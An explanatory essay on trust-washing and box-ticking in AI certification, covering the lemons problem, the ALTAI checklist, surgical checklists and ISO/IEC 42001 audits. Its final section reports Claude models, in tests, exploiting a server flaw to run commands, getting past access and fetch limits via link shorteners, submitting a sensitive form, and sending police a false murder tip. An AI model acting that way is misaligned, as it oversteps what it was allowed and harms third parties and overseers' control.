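# Trust-washing and box-ticking in the certification of trustworthy AI

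## Certification, trust and trust-washing: the basic ideas

A certificate of trustworthy AI is a written statement by an independent body that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets a stated standard. Companies also use checklists, audits and labels to show customers, regulators and the public that a system is safe, fair or well run. Critics worry that any of these can make a system look better than it is. Trust-washing means using such signs to win trust that the product or organisation has not earned. Box-ticking means formally meeting a requirement without serving its purpose.

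Suppose a hospital manager is choosing a program to summarise patients' notes, and one vendor's website carries a TRUSTe seal for responsible AI. The privacy company TrustArc sells the certification behind that seal. It tells prospective clients that the certification will show their customers that "products, services, or operations" use AI with data protection and privacy in mind. It also says that it has issued more than 10,000 certifications and that the seal signifies "unwavering commitment to AI governance".

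The manager can reasonably infer that somebody looked at how the vendor handles data, but not much more. The seal can apply to a product, a service or an operation, so the check may have concerned the program itself or only the office procedures around it. The 10,000 certifications may not all be for AI. A privacy check also doesn't establish accuracy. A program could keep every record confidential and still leave a penicillin allergy out of the summary, which is the kind of error the manager most needs to know about. None of this makes the seal dishonest, but it may cover something other than what the manager wanted to find out.

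### Trust and trustworthiness

The seal affects the manager's trust, which is an attitude, but the manager needs trustworthiness, a property of the program or its maker that may or may not justify that trust. Researchers also confuse the two. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues review 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and note that scholars use "trustworthiness" for both an objective attribute of a system and a user's perception of it. This confusion matters for labels because an experiment can show that a label raises "perceived trustworthiness" without providing any evidence about the product.

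More trust is not always better. *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare* (Bürger, Amann and colleagues, 2024) describes two mistakes: trusting someone who does not deserve it, and withholding trust from someone who does. A doctor can harm patients by following a bad diagnostic tool or by ignoring a well-validated one. Yet policy documents rarely warn against excessive trust. The paper cites a review of AI ethics guidelines that found only one that did so explicitly. A good certificate should raise trust in good systems without raising it in bad ones.

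Some philosophers consider the phrase "trustworthy AI" a category mistake. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, called the idea "conceptual nonsense" in an April 2019 newspaper article, arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy (extracts reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*). Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces the objection to an older distinction between trust and reliance. People are disappointed when a shelf they rely on collapses, but they feel betrayed when a friend they trust breaks a promise. On this view, trusting someone means expecting goodwill or commitment from them, and a machine has neither.

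The philosopher Mark Ryan, whose 2020 argument Freiman sets out, considers three accounts of trust. He argues that AI cannot qualify if trust is a belief in someone's goodwill, since goodwill does not motivate it, or if trust is an expectation that someone will honour a moral responsibility. AI easily qualifies if trust is only a calculation that something will perform as predicted, but Ryan thinks the right word for that is reliance. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Others find this conception of trust too narrow. Braun, Bleher and Hummel point out that people trust things that are not human beings, such as prostheses, guide dogs and institutions.

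Freiman shares the worry behind the objection, that people who treat a system as a moral agent will stop holding its designers, operators and auditors to account. But he expects policymakers and engineers to keep using the term "trustworthy AI" whatever philosophers do, and thinks a campaign to correct them would be a waste of effort. He would rather scholars study who asks for the public's trust and what power they hold. His prediction about usage doesn't settle the conceptual question.

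The objection matters less for certification than it seems to, because most of what a certifier could usefully say about a "trustworthy" program can be restated as claims about reliability and about people. For example, the certifier could say that the program omits a recorded allergy in fewer than a stated number of summaries, and that the vendor must tell customers when it changes the model. A buyer can try to restate any label this way. If this produces no such claims, the buyer has learned little from the word "trustworthy".

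### Why buyers want a certificate at all

Sellers usually know more about the quality of their products than buyers do. Pfeuffer, in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, starts from this gap, noting that people choosing an AI product mostly know little about how trustworthy it is and so may trust or distrust it wrongly. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed, in "The Market for 'Lemons'", that such a gap can also drive good products off the market.

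In an invented example, half the AI products on a market are good. Each is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make, because careful testing is expensive. The other half are bad, worth 40 and costing 30. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average value, 70. At that price the makers of good products lose 10 on every sale, so they leave the market. Once buyers realise that only bad products remain, the price drops to 40. The good products are gone, even though buyers would have paid more than 80 for a product they knew was good.

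A credible check fixes this. If only good products can get a certificate, their makers can charge up to 100 and would pay up to 20 a sale to be certified. But the makers of bad products would pay more, because a certificate would raise their earnings on a sale from 10 to 70. So the sellers with the strongest reason to want a certificate are the ones who should not have it, and whether certification works depends on how often they get it. Suppose the certifier charges nothing and passes every good product. If it also passes more than half of the bad ones, the average certified product is worth less than 80 to a buyer, and the makers of good products leave the market, as they did without certificates.

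Real buyers have other protections, such as guarantees and brand names, which Akerlof also discussed. Still, the example explains why AI certification attracts both hope and suspicion. *Market Development* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, suggests that a market for trustworthy AI could gain traction if public or private bodies graded or certified systems. It adds, based on earlier certification projects, that trust and adoption depend on transparency and clear metrics. The sales material gives grounds for suspicion. Nemko Digital, which offers an "AI Trust Mark", recommends it even to providers of low-risk AI, because certification can be "a powerful differentiator" when customers choose between suppliers. This is Akerlof's reasoning from the seller's side, but a seller with a poor product has just as much reason to want the mark.

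### The chain of assurance

Several organisations help turn a written requirement into a seal on a website, and buyers rarely see more than the last of them. The process begins with a standard, a document that lists requirements. The body that writes it usually does not check whether anyone meets it. For example, ISO, the international standards organisation, publishes ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, but it does not inspect companies or award certificates, as the think tank CEPA explains.

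A scheme owner turns the standard into a procedure by deciding what evidence auditors must gather, how often they return and what the client, the company seeking certification, may print on its packaging once certified. The certification body then assesses the client and issues the certificate if the client passes. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial, and formally recognises it. CEPA reports that in January 2026 the British Standards Institution became the first body that the United Kingdom's accreditation service had accredited to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Finally, the client displays a mark, and a reader, such as the hospital manager, interprets it.

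One firm can fill several of these roles by writing its own criteria, assessing clients against them and licensing its own seal, with no accreditation body overseeing it. Its seal looks much like one from an accredited body. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the work of an international group of certification specialists, holds that a certification body will typically need accreditation to offer legitimate services.

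A certificate can also be of little use even when every link in the chain behind it is sound. The Toronto group found that early drafts of AI governance standards either deliberately left "responsible" development undefined or defined it in detail, in ways that might not match what governments or the public want. The drafts focused on how organisations make and carry out decisions, and did not settle whether those decisions should aim at safety, efficiency or profit. An accredited body can audit a company carefully against such a standard and issue a valid certificate, and the reader may still learn nothing about safety. The group wants governments to set the aims because it doubts that standards committees have the legitimacy to do so. That seems right, but it makes the value of a certificate depend on political decisions that many governments have not yet made.

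### Who checks, and what they produce

In a first-party assessment, a maker checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, someone with an interest in using the product checks it, such as a bank that inspects a supplier's software before buying it. In a third-party assessment, such as certification, an organisation independent of both checks it.

AI researchers often use the same words to mean different things. For the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, a third-party audit is one done by journalists, independent researchers or others who have no contract with the company being audited. But the Toronto group counts firms that sell audits and certificates as third parties. On a certificate, "third-party" normally means that the assessor is outside the company but paid by it.

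These checks also produce different results. An audit is an examination that produces findings, which may be damning. A certificate is a judgment that the client met the standard. A label is a public sign that may be based on a certificate, the maker's word or nothing. In a self-declaration, the maker itself states that it complies.

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by the law professor Ellen Goodman and the think tank's Julia Trehu, also distinguishes audits from assessments. An audit compares a firm with outside standards, while an assessment compares it with its own goals. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which several court rulings went against it, including some that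 suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessment could still have been honest, because a company can meet its own goals while breaking the law.

Facebook's civil rights audit is the opposite case, a harsh report with weak consequences. The company commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors' final report of July 2020 ran to 89 pages and called some of Facebook's decisions on posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them. Goodman and Trehu treat the episode as a warning about audit-washing, because no common standard defined failure and nothing obliged Facebook to act. But it is an awkward example of washing, because the auditors published what they found and the headlines were terrible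 for the company. The case shows more clearly that an honest audit does not by itself change anything.

### From ethics washing to trust-washing

Terms such as "trust-washing" and "ethics washing" derive from "greenwashing", the practice of winning an environmental reputation through cosmetic steps. "Ethics washing" was in print by 2018, when Wagner used it in the subtitle of *Ethics as an escape from regulation* and credited a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May. Wagner complained that governments and companies were treating ethics as an easy substitute for law. He described a conference panel on which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, while disclaiming responsibility for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

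Metzinger took up the term in April 2019, when the European expert group published its guidelines for trustworthy AI. Times Higher Education reported that he told university leaders that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* attributes the same definition to him and describes how members of the group fought over the text and pushed its long-term risks into a footnote. Metzinger took part in that fight, which matters when weighing his charge, but he also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

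His definition is narrow, since it requires an attempt to hold off regulation, and later writers loosened it. Freiman quotes the scholar Ben Green's formulation, which also covers a façade of ethics behind which a company carries on much as before. The term "audit-washing" came in September 2022 with Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, an earlier version of the German Marshall Fund paper. They use it for a company claiming credit for an audit without doing the work, because the audit was inadequate or had no clear standard.

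"Trust-washing" has no comparable founding text, and nobody can date its first use with much confidence. People were describing the practice before the term was established. In a 2020 passage quoted by Freiman, Rieder, Simon and Wong doubted "recent efforts to sell trustworthy AI as a ready-made label or brand". According to Bürger and colleagues, Metzinger warned of self-invented quality seals and unvalidated certificates for ethical AI "made in Europe". The newer term is useful because it covers seals, audits and ethics boards, and because it names the trust that the company wants to gain.

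"AI washing" is mostly distinct from trust-washing, despite the similar name. Rockel (2024), in *Is that AI product or service the real deal?*, reports a warning from Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, about businesses that make false or misleading claims about their AI. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) contrasts AI washing, which appeals to the prestige of innovation, with greenwashing, which appeals to environmental virtue. A company that passes off a simple rule-based program as advanced AI is AI washing, while one that advertises a meaningless safety seal for a real and powerful model is trust-washing. The two can overlap, for example when a company advertises an automated bias monitor that does not exist.

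### Deception, box-ticking and misreading

A buyer may wrongly trust a certified product for at least three reasons. The company may have lied, by forging a certificate or hiding a known fault from the auditor. Its staff may have filled in every form in good faith without ever asking whether the system was safe. Or everyone may have done honest work on a narrow question, and the buyer assumed the certificate covered more, as the hospital manager might with a privacy seal. Bürger and colleagues similarly distinguish intentional abuse of the term "trustworthy AI" from unintentional misuse, and blame both on the lack of a definition precise enough to test against.

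A better definition would help, but it would not solve all three problems. Stopping liars takes investigators, penalties and a public register where buyers can look up a certificate. Penalties do little for sincere box-tickers, who will probably respond by producing more paperwork. They need requirements based on results, and someone with the authority to stop a launch when the results are bad. For misread certificates, a plain statement of scope beside the mark is enough: which system, use and risks the certificate covers, and when it expires. On a fraudulent certificate, however, that detail would make the fraud more convincing.

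The hard cases lie in between. CEPA notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification for parts of their AI operations. A company that says so accurately in a technical document has done nothing wrong. But it is trust-washing, even with a genuine certificate, if it displays the mark where it knows customers will think the certification covers all of its AI operations.

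## How an ethics checklist becomes a box-ticking exercise

Before anyone can certify or label an AI system, someone has to turn ethical principles into criteria. Companies and public bodies have often done this by writing a list of questions. One of the best known is *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote so that organisations could assess their own systems. It breaks down each of the seven requirements in the group's 2019 ethics guidelines, including privacy, transparency and fairness, into questions for the people who build, buy or use a system.

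ALTAI is not a certification scheme. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the requirements. According to *How to complete ALTAI*, the group's instructions for the web version, only the organisation doing the assessment can see its results.

The group's own 2019 guidelines warn that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes". They describe it as the work of identifying requirements, evaluating solutions and improving outcomes for as long as the system is in use. The European Commission's web page for the guidelines, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), calls ALTAI a "checklist". A checklist can prompt the work that the guidelines describe, but it can also replace that work.

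### Fairness on its way to a score

Fairness should lose less than the other principles when it is turned into a checklist. McCormack and Bendechache (2024) drew on 63 publications for *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* and found that researchers had developed measurable criteria for fairness further than for any of the other six principles.

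Suppose the vendor of the hospital's note-summarising program completes ALTAI. In this invented case, the program has summarised the notes of 10,000 patients with a recorded allergy, of whom 1,000 spoke to their doctors through an interpreter. It left out the allergy for 40 of those 1,000 patients (1 in 25), but for only 45 of the other 9,000 (1 in 200). The vendor has never compared the two groups, and the overall error rate of 85 in 10,000, which is below 1%, gives the vendor no reason to do so.

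ALTAI makes the principle of fairness part of a requirement called "Diversity, Non-discrimination and Fairness", which also covers access for disabled people and consultation with stakeholders. The requirement's introduction also mentions companies that collude on prices. But the requirement doesn't specify which groups a system should treat alike, or in what respect. The vendor decides, and could aim for equal error rates across all groups of patients or only between men and women. A list for every kind of AI system probably has to leave that choice open.

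The requirement then becomes a set of questions. One is whether the team considered the "diversity and representativeness" of the people in its data. Another is "Did you establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system?" Both are about what the team did, although the requirement was about the system. A team can consider representativeness in a ten-minute meeting and keep using the same data.

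Some of the follow-up questions are better. The list prompts teams to consult affected communities about how to define fairness, and to find metrics that test the definition they choose. But the question about representativeness appears twice in almost the same words, the second time beginning with "where relevant".

The vendor discussed its data, so it answers yes to the first question. It defines fairness as equal accuracy for men and women and has measured that, so it answers yes to the question about metrics. It also has an email address for complaints, which loosely counts as a mechanism. All these answers are true. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, object that such yes-or-no items present complicated decisions as "a deceptively simple compliance process". *From P4 medicine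 to P5 medicine*, which recommends ALTAI for hospital tools, likewise says that a bare yes or no is not enough and that designers should justify choosing one safeguard over another.

Finally, the team turns its answers into a score. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) explains that users of the web version rate themselves at the end of each part, from 0 for "non-existing" to 4 for "fully adequate". The tool then draws a chart with one axis per requirement and lists recommendations. After answering yes to a series of questions, the vendor gives itself a 4 for fairness, and the chart doesn't show the 40 missed allergies.

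Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, found further problems with the scoring. The tool does not show users how much each question contributes to the score. It also takes no account of risk, so a program that allocates aeroplane seats is scored on the same scale as one that helps to fly the plane. Under ALTAI, organisations should assess the effect on fundamental rights first, but a terrible result there does not lower the score.

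Rajamäki and colleagues tried the tool on three pilot projects that used AI in health care for older people. The expert group recommends a multidisciplinary team, but a single coordinator answered for each pilot. The tool produced 43 recommendations on fairness, more than on any other requirement. Yet the pilots scored worst on technical robustness and safety, for which two of the three received no recommendations. A low score should come with a list of things to fix, but this tool can give a low score without one.

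The scores can also be used in ways their makers didn't intend. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes a system whose developers had a mixed business and technical team complete the questionnaire. The paper acknowledges the tool's limitations but still presents the team's opinion of its own work as a research finding. The resulting chart appears among the evaluation results, under "AI trustworthiness", and the paper reports that the system "excels" in privacy and data governance.

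The High-Level Expert Group on AI did try to make its questions more precise. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) reports that more than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot of an earlier version. One of them, Allied for Startups (2019), asked for specific questions that lead to action and a list that would not overwhelm a founder who is also the compliance officer and HR manager. The group responded with a shorter list and fewer adjectives open to interpretation, according to its website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

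The two requests conflict, though, because a short list meant for every industry cannot be specific about any of them. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues) notes that general-purpose resources may not be specific enough for people to use.

### Decoupling and rituals of verification

Vague questions make box-ticking easy. A 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", offers an explanation for why a company would settle for it. They argued that organisations adopt many of their policies and procedures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Meeting that expectation brings legitimacy, and with it money and protection from blame. But the expected procedures may get in the way of daily work or conflict with each other. So organisations maintain the formal structure, let staff work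 as they need to, and avoid checking closely whether the two match. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

The vendor's ethics process could easily become decoupled from its engineering without anyone lying. The hospital's purchasing office wants to see an ethics process, so the vendor appoints an ethics lead, who completes ALTAI after the engineers have settled the design and the release date. This satisfies the purchasing office, though the engineers may never have seen the questions. A buyer who suspects decoupling could ask the vendor to name a release the checklist delayed or a feature it changed.

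In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors can seldom inspect all of an organisation's work, so they inspect its controls over that work, and organisations respond by producing the records that auditors need. The audit reassures people whether or not the work is any good. When a scandal shows that this reassurance was unfounded, the usual remedy is more auditing.

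Power also described colonisation, which is close to the opposite of decoupling. In colonisation, the audit changes the work because staff start doing whatever leaves a record. The vendor's engineers, for example, might write minutes of fairness meetings when they could be reading bad summaries. Trying to prevent decoupling could make this worse, since the obvious way to prove that people follow a procedure is to demand more records of it.

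These are theories about why checking goes wrong, and neither provides an estimate of how often it does.

### Whether better proof would help

One response to Power is to replace ritual with evidence that outsiders can check. In principle, a company can keep its model secret and still publish a cryptographic proof of the model's score on a given test. Outsiders can also query a model and use statistics to check a claim about it. Both methods seem much better than a self-awarded score of 4 out of 4.

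In *Don't Trust the Process*, a paper for the June 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability, Paris, Moon and Guo argue that such verification methods can undermine accountability. They accept that developers may be tempted to exaggerate how well their systems perform or how responsibly they work, and that developers cite trade secrets, privacy and security to limit outside access. But to build a verification method, researchers first have to turn a messy governance problem into a computational one. According to Paris and colleagues, researchers rely on shared, unexamined assumptions when they do this, and commit systematic fallacies. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and everyone else trusts the process more than they should.

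Suppose the vendor of the note-summarising program proves mathematically that the program reported 99% of the allergies in a test set. If the vendor chose a test set with no patients who used an interpreter, the proof is still valid, but the program is no safer than before. A reader might well trust this proof more than a ticked box, and so be more misled by it.

Paris and colleagues write about cryptographic and statistical verification rather than questionnaires like ALTAI, but both go wrong at a similar point, when somebody replaces a question about people with one that a procedure can answer. Proof is still useful, because a vendor that cannot fake its score is better than one that can. Paris and colleagues themselves want more rigorous verification, with non-technical methods alongside the technical ones. But even when a proof shows that a score is genuine, people still have to argue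 about whether the test was the right one.

### The surgical checklist

No large trial has tested whether AI ethics checklists prevent harm, but surgery has evidence close to that. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity, the planned operation and any known allergies.

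In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that after hospitals in eight cities around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. The study also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from about a third to more than half, so the staff were doing more than ticking boxes.

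Health systems adopted the checklist widely after that, and Ontario required its hospitals to report on their use of it. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 Ontario hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, and complications hardly changed.

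One possible explanation is that the first study overestimated the benefit. It compared each hospital with its own past and had no control group, so other improvements during the same months would have looked like effects of the checklist. Staff may also have taken more care because researchers were watching.

Ontario also had less room to improve, because its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals reached with it. The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The result's margin of error excludes anything like the halving of deaths in the first study, but allows for a reduction of up to about a fifth. At Ontario's starting rate, that would be roughly 14 fewer deaths per 10,000 operations, which would be well worth having.

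Or perhaps Ontario's surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The nearly perfect compliance figures came from the hospitals themselves. Levy and colleagues (2012) had observers watch 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed full compliance with the checks before incision. The team did not carry out every item in any of the operations. In a commentary published alongside the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape thought the most likely reason for the disappointing result was that teams had not really used the checklist.

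Leape may be right, but supporters of a checklist can use his explanation to dismiss any bad result by saying that people didn't use the checklist properly. The explanation is also less reassuring to a regulator than to a surgeon, because a regulator can order every hospital to have a checklist and report on it, which is roughly what Ontario did, but it is much harder to order surgical teams to pause and listen to each other. If mandates mostly lead teams to tick boxes, people who want to make AI ethics checklists compulsory should worry.

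Aviation had similar trouble earlier. Madaio and colleagues recount that several airline crashes in the 1980s led researchers to study why pilots misused checklists. Pilots skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks, or ran several together, and missed critical actions. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and the airlines seldom adapted them. The researchers recommended fitting each list to how the airline worked and having the co-pilot read out every item while the pilot confirmed it.

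Pilots and surgeons mostly know in advance which actions matter, and a checklist helps them remember. An AI team may not know which patients its program will fail. For this reason, Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a better model for AI checklists. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody could have listed beforehand. There is little research on whether those checklists work.

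### Experiments on software developers

The best-known experiments on developers were run several years ago, before language models wrote much software. They tested whether documents could change what developers noticed or decided, but not whether their products became safer.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, affects people's decisions. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short dilemmas. A random half read a short version of the code first. Reading it made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to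 cheat on pollution tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had read the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment by McNamara and colleagues is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. The researchers told the comparison group that their imaginary employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general reminder to behave well. The groups were also too small to reveal a modest effect. Some earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code, while others found no effect.

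In a side result, none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the cheating software, while the other students were significantly more willing to. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so recognising the scandal might not be what changed their answers. Still, one memorable case might influence decisions more than a page of principles.

Karen Boyd's 2021 experiment on datasheets supports the same conclusion. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and what people should use it for. Boyd asked machine-learning engineers to think aloud while working with unfamiliar data, and gave only some of them a datasheet. The engineers who had one were more likely to notice ethical problems. The study was small, and an engineer who notices a problem may still lack the time or authority to fix it. But a datasheet describes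 the specific data an engineer is using, which neither the ACM code nor ALTAI can do.

To draft a fairness checklist, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies or worked with them in design workshops. The checklist covers six stages of a product's life, from first idea to later updates. The researchers found that fairness work in these companies was mostly improvised and depended on individuals who cared about it. Practitioners thought a checklist could give those individuals some backing, but only if it fitted the team's existing routines and the company's culture supported it. These are practitioners' informed opinions, and the study did not test whether products became fairer. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same researchers, starts from earlier evidence that organisational factors create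 gaps between how fairness tools should work and how people use them.

### In defence of checklists, and a better item

Radclyffe and colleagues criticise ALTAI but also call it "a great step in the right direction". For years, organisations had published principles and often done nothing further, whereas ALTAI covers actual procedures and offers a starting point. It is also cheap to use. In the three health pilots, the coordinators received 43 suggestions about fairness, some of which they might never have thought of. A junior engineer nervous about raising a problem can point to an item on the list. A written "yes" also creates a record, so after an accident someone can ask who gave that answer and why.

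However, one of the benefits that Radclyffe and colleagues describe sounds more like a warning. They suggest that if a system with a high score fails, the organisation can say that "we did everything reasonably expected of us", provided someone keeps updating the list. But our imaginary vendor could say the same about its missed allergies and cite its perfect fairness score. A checklist that protects a company after a failure gives it a reason to fill in the form but little reason to look for the failure beforehand.

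Better items would help. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* pairs ALTAI's requirements with what an organisation should demonstrate and examples of the evidence. For human oversight, for instance, the evidence includes controls that let clinicians overrule the system. An item also needs an owner, a threshold and a consequence for failure. ALTAI contains a question about whether the team has "processes to test and monitor for potential biases". For the note-summarising program, a stronger version might read:

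> Before each release, the clinical safety lead, who does not report to the product team, runs the program on 600 new records from each listed group of patients, including patients who used an interpreter. Every record documents an allergy. Two nurses compare each summary with its record. If the program omits even one allergy, the vendor does not release it. The lead sends all results, including failures, to the hospitals that use the program.

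The test uses 600 records because a program that misses 1 allergy in 200 has only about a 5% chance of getting through that many without a miss (0.995^600), so a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is lower. With only 50 records, a program that misses 1 in 25 would still pass about 13% of the time. But a rule that allows no misses would also fail a much better program, one that misses only 1 in 1,000, about 45% of the time in any one group. The vendor might reasonably prefer to test more records and allow a few misses.

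A determined vendor could still get around this item, for example by leaving a difficult group off the list. A small company may also struggle to pay nurses to read thousands of summaries. The item covers only one kind of error in one product, and wrong doses and invented diagnoses would each need their own. A team with a deadline would understandably rather answer yes to a question about whether it has a process.

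## What AI certificates and labels cover

AI certificates differ most in what the assessor checks against their criteria. An auditor may read a company's procedures, a laboratory may test one version of a model, or a company may examine its own product and sign a declaration.

### ISO/IEC 42001: how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard that covers how an organisation runs its work. A company must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems, make particular people responsible for them, monitor the results and correct what goes wrong. The standard sets no maximum error rate for any kind of AI.

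Auditors also work from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the certification of all kinds of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which came out in July 2025 and adds rules for AI. Much of both standards appears in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist that India's accreditation body uses to vet certification bodies.

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's note-summarising program applies for a certificate. It first defines the scope, the part of its business it wants certified. It may leave out whole products, but the certification body must make sure that the scope covers all the significant processes and risks for the systems it includes. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from, and the vendor also writes a statement of applicability explaining which of them it applies and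 why it has left out the rest.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents that describe the management system, including the risk assessment, and decide whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they interview staff, watch them work and go through records to evaluate whether the vendor has put the system into effect and to confirm that it "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures".

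This certificate differs from a safety test mainly because auditors check the vendor against its own policies and targets. Suppose the vendor's policy is to investigate every reported omission within 30 days, and its target is to miss fewer than 1% of allergies. The auditors find that staff investigate on time and that the program misses 0.85%. The vendor can pass, even though the program omits the allergy for 4% of patients who used an interpreter.

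An alert auditor might ask why the risk assessment doesn't mention language, since the rules require auditors to check that the vendor has identified the controls it needs. But the auditor would be questioning the vendor's analysis, without running the program. The audit can even go ahead without access to source code or raw data if the certification body decides that it would still be adequate.

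Auditors also see only a sample of the evidence. If staff had skipped 10 of 200 investigations, an auditor who picked 10 files at random would find none of the skipped ones about 59% of the time. Auditors must warn the vendor about sampling at the closing meeting and again in their report. But the report is confidential, so the vendor's customers don't normally see it.

Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The vendor must correct any major failure first, but needs only an acceptable plan for correcting a minor one. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system, and carry out a fuller recertification audit in the third year. Between visits, the vendor must report changes such as new owners, new senior managers or major revisions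 to its procedures. The rules don't list a new model among their examples, so the vendor might replace the model behind its program several times before an auditor asks about it.

A good argument for certifying a vendor's procedures is that they carry over to new versions of a program, while a test result describes only one version. A vendor that releases updates every month will soon replace the version that was tested. A hospital signing a five-year contract may therefore care more about sound procedures for testing each release than about a high score for last spring's model, provided the vendor's targets are worth meeting.

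The rules on advertising reflect these limits. Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. NABCB also reproduces a ban on putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging, and on suggesting that the certificate covers activities outside its scope. A company therefore breaks the rules if it displays a genuine mark where customers will think the product itself is certified. The certification body, which the company pays, is responsible for stopping this. The certificate gives the version number of the statement of applicability but not its contents, so a buyer who wants to know which controls the vendor left out has to ask for the statement.

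### Anthropic's certificate and its incident report

An outsider can check some of this for a company such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and named the issuer as Schellman Compliance, which holds accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry dated 21 October 2025. Anthropic's help pages list the standard among its current credentials, in an article about commercial products such as Claude for Work that refers users of the consumer versions elsewhere. Schellman's *ISO business policy* refers readers to a directory for looking up a client's status.

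The certificate is therefore very likely genuine and current, but the announcement, registry entry and help page don't give its scope or expiry date. Both should appear on the certificate, which Anthropic offers through its Trust Center. On the usual three-year cycle, it would expire around January 2028. Schellman issued it before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so the first audit cannot have followed the final AI-specific rules, though later audits may have.

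In the announcement, Anthropic described its framework as including "Rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". Auditors can confirm that a company tests and monitors its models without confirming that the models behave as intended, but a hurried reader could mistake the description for a finding about Claude's behaviour.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less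 severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

During a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip came to light two months later (Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Loupia, 2026; Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

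Schellman certified a management system, which exists to catch and correct faults because every organisation has some, so the incidents on this list do not make the certificate worthless. The company found the behaviour, notified each agency, briefed the White House, published an account and removed the access that had made the incidents possible. A company with worse monitoring might have had the same incidents without finding them, and so published nothing.

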